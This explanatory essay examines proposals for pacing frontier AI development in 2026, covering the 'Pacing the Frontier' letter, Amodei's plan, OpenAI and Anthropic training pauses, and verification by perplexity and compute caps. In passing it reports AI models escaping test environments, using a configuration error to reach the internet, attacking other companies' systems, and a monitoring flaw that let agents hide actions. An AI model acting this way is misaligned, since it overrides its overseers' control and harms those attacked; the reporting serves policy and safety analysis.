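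Gloor adds that slowing AI too late is a worse mistake than slowing it too early, because it cannot be undone. If transformative AI is more than a decade away, a developer that evades an early limit cannot do catastrophic harm yet, so slowing too early might still turn out fine. Governments also could not hold AI just short of the dangerous level indefinitely. Algorithms would keep improving even if governments enforced limits on computing perfectly, so some of the slowing would have to come earlier.

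The events of 2026 support both sides. Leading developers did not stop when asked to in a well-known open letter in 2023, but two of them paused some of their work in 2026 after their own models had broken into other companies' systems. Evidence of danger seems to have made them more willing to slow down. But the pauses were short, and no company had to trust its rivals to pause too.

### The letter and Amodei's essay

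On 28 July 2026, just over two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In an early count quoted by Mowshowitz, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's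 and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He therefore wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

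Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

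Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, but the two governments that matter most, the US and China, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026, both of OpenAI's main pauses had ended, while Anthropic's most recent one had just begun.

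| Company and month | What the company paused | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Ended; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Ended on 1 October |
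| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its latest model, for at least six weeks | Due to last until January |

OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and the company moved resources to safety work (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI gives the dates in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

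The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival holding back because of OpenAI's pause could therefore have kept waiting for three weeks after the pause had ended.

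Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. By Lifland's estimates, the two measures together would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about a month, provided Anthropic kept the waiting period throughout takeoff. That is less than a tenth of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for, and the measures would slow only one company. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, so he has some reason to consider their effect small, though he praises the waiting period and wants it extended.

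Progress also sped up while the companies were pausing. A few weeks before Anthropic's announcement, METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

### Getting rivals to take part

American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. A company that stopped alone for six months would probably fall behind, and a competitor would build the most advanced AI with little delay. A lasting slowdown therefore requires all the leading developers to take part.

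AI companies may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting voluntary standards anyway, because laws take time. The White House accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

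### Checking that everyone has slowed down

An agreement also needs a measure that inspectors can apply to every company. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they have better ways to monitor AI. One of his measures is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that score below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

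Companies cannot compare these scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the score for each token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 180 scores 0.65 and appears to have passed the whole range that Pachocki is worried about.

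Measuring loss per character would correct this, but the companies would also need a shared test. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Exame also notes that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score, and that no company has agreed to the proposal. Pachocki accepts that perplexity would have to be one measure among several.

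Embedded evaluators could check much more than a single score, including what a company does with its models between releases, but they might not see everything. The Straits Times reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A company that cannot see what its agents are doing cannot prove to a rival that they have stopped doing research. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

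### Limiting research as well as training

A limit on training compute doesn't stop algorithms from improving. If governments froze the computing power of the largest training runs while algorithms continued to make training three times as efficient each year, Davidson's 10,000-fold gap would take 8.4 years to cross, about twice as long as at the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. But if AI researchers made algorithms improve tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years again, and the freeze would only have offset the acceleration. The freeze would also get harder to enforce as smaller clusters became enough to train equally capable models.

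*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing AI development than computation alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Pachocki expects that AI-driven research could lead to a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

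Two main proposals would slow research directly. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland would also cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He prefers this to Amodei's other proposal, which would block models above certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved too. With a cap, officials would not have to judge whether each model was safe, which is hard in Karnofsky's "grey zone". But inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use, and a company's AI agents may do both on the same chips.

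### Lost benefits and the lead over China

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of transformative AI. If AI would cure a disease that kills 500,000 people a year, a net delay of six months would lead to about 250,000 more deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a complete halt partly because it would delay such benefits. A waiting period would delay fewer of them than a general pause, because customers could still use new models while the company kept them out of its own research.

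The other common objection is that China would take the lead. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions. His "extra year or two" is longer than that, so American companies could not delay that long without falling behind unless something also slowed Chinese developers. He proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that such measures, together with the existing lead, leave enough room for reasonable precautions.

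That may be true of precautions that take a few months, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. The two governments could start from the US–China dialogue, but the United States would have to use the pause to persuade a Chinese government that reacted with hostility even to Amodei's much milder proposal.
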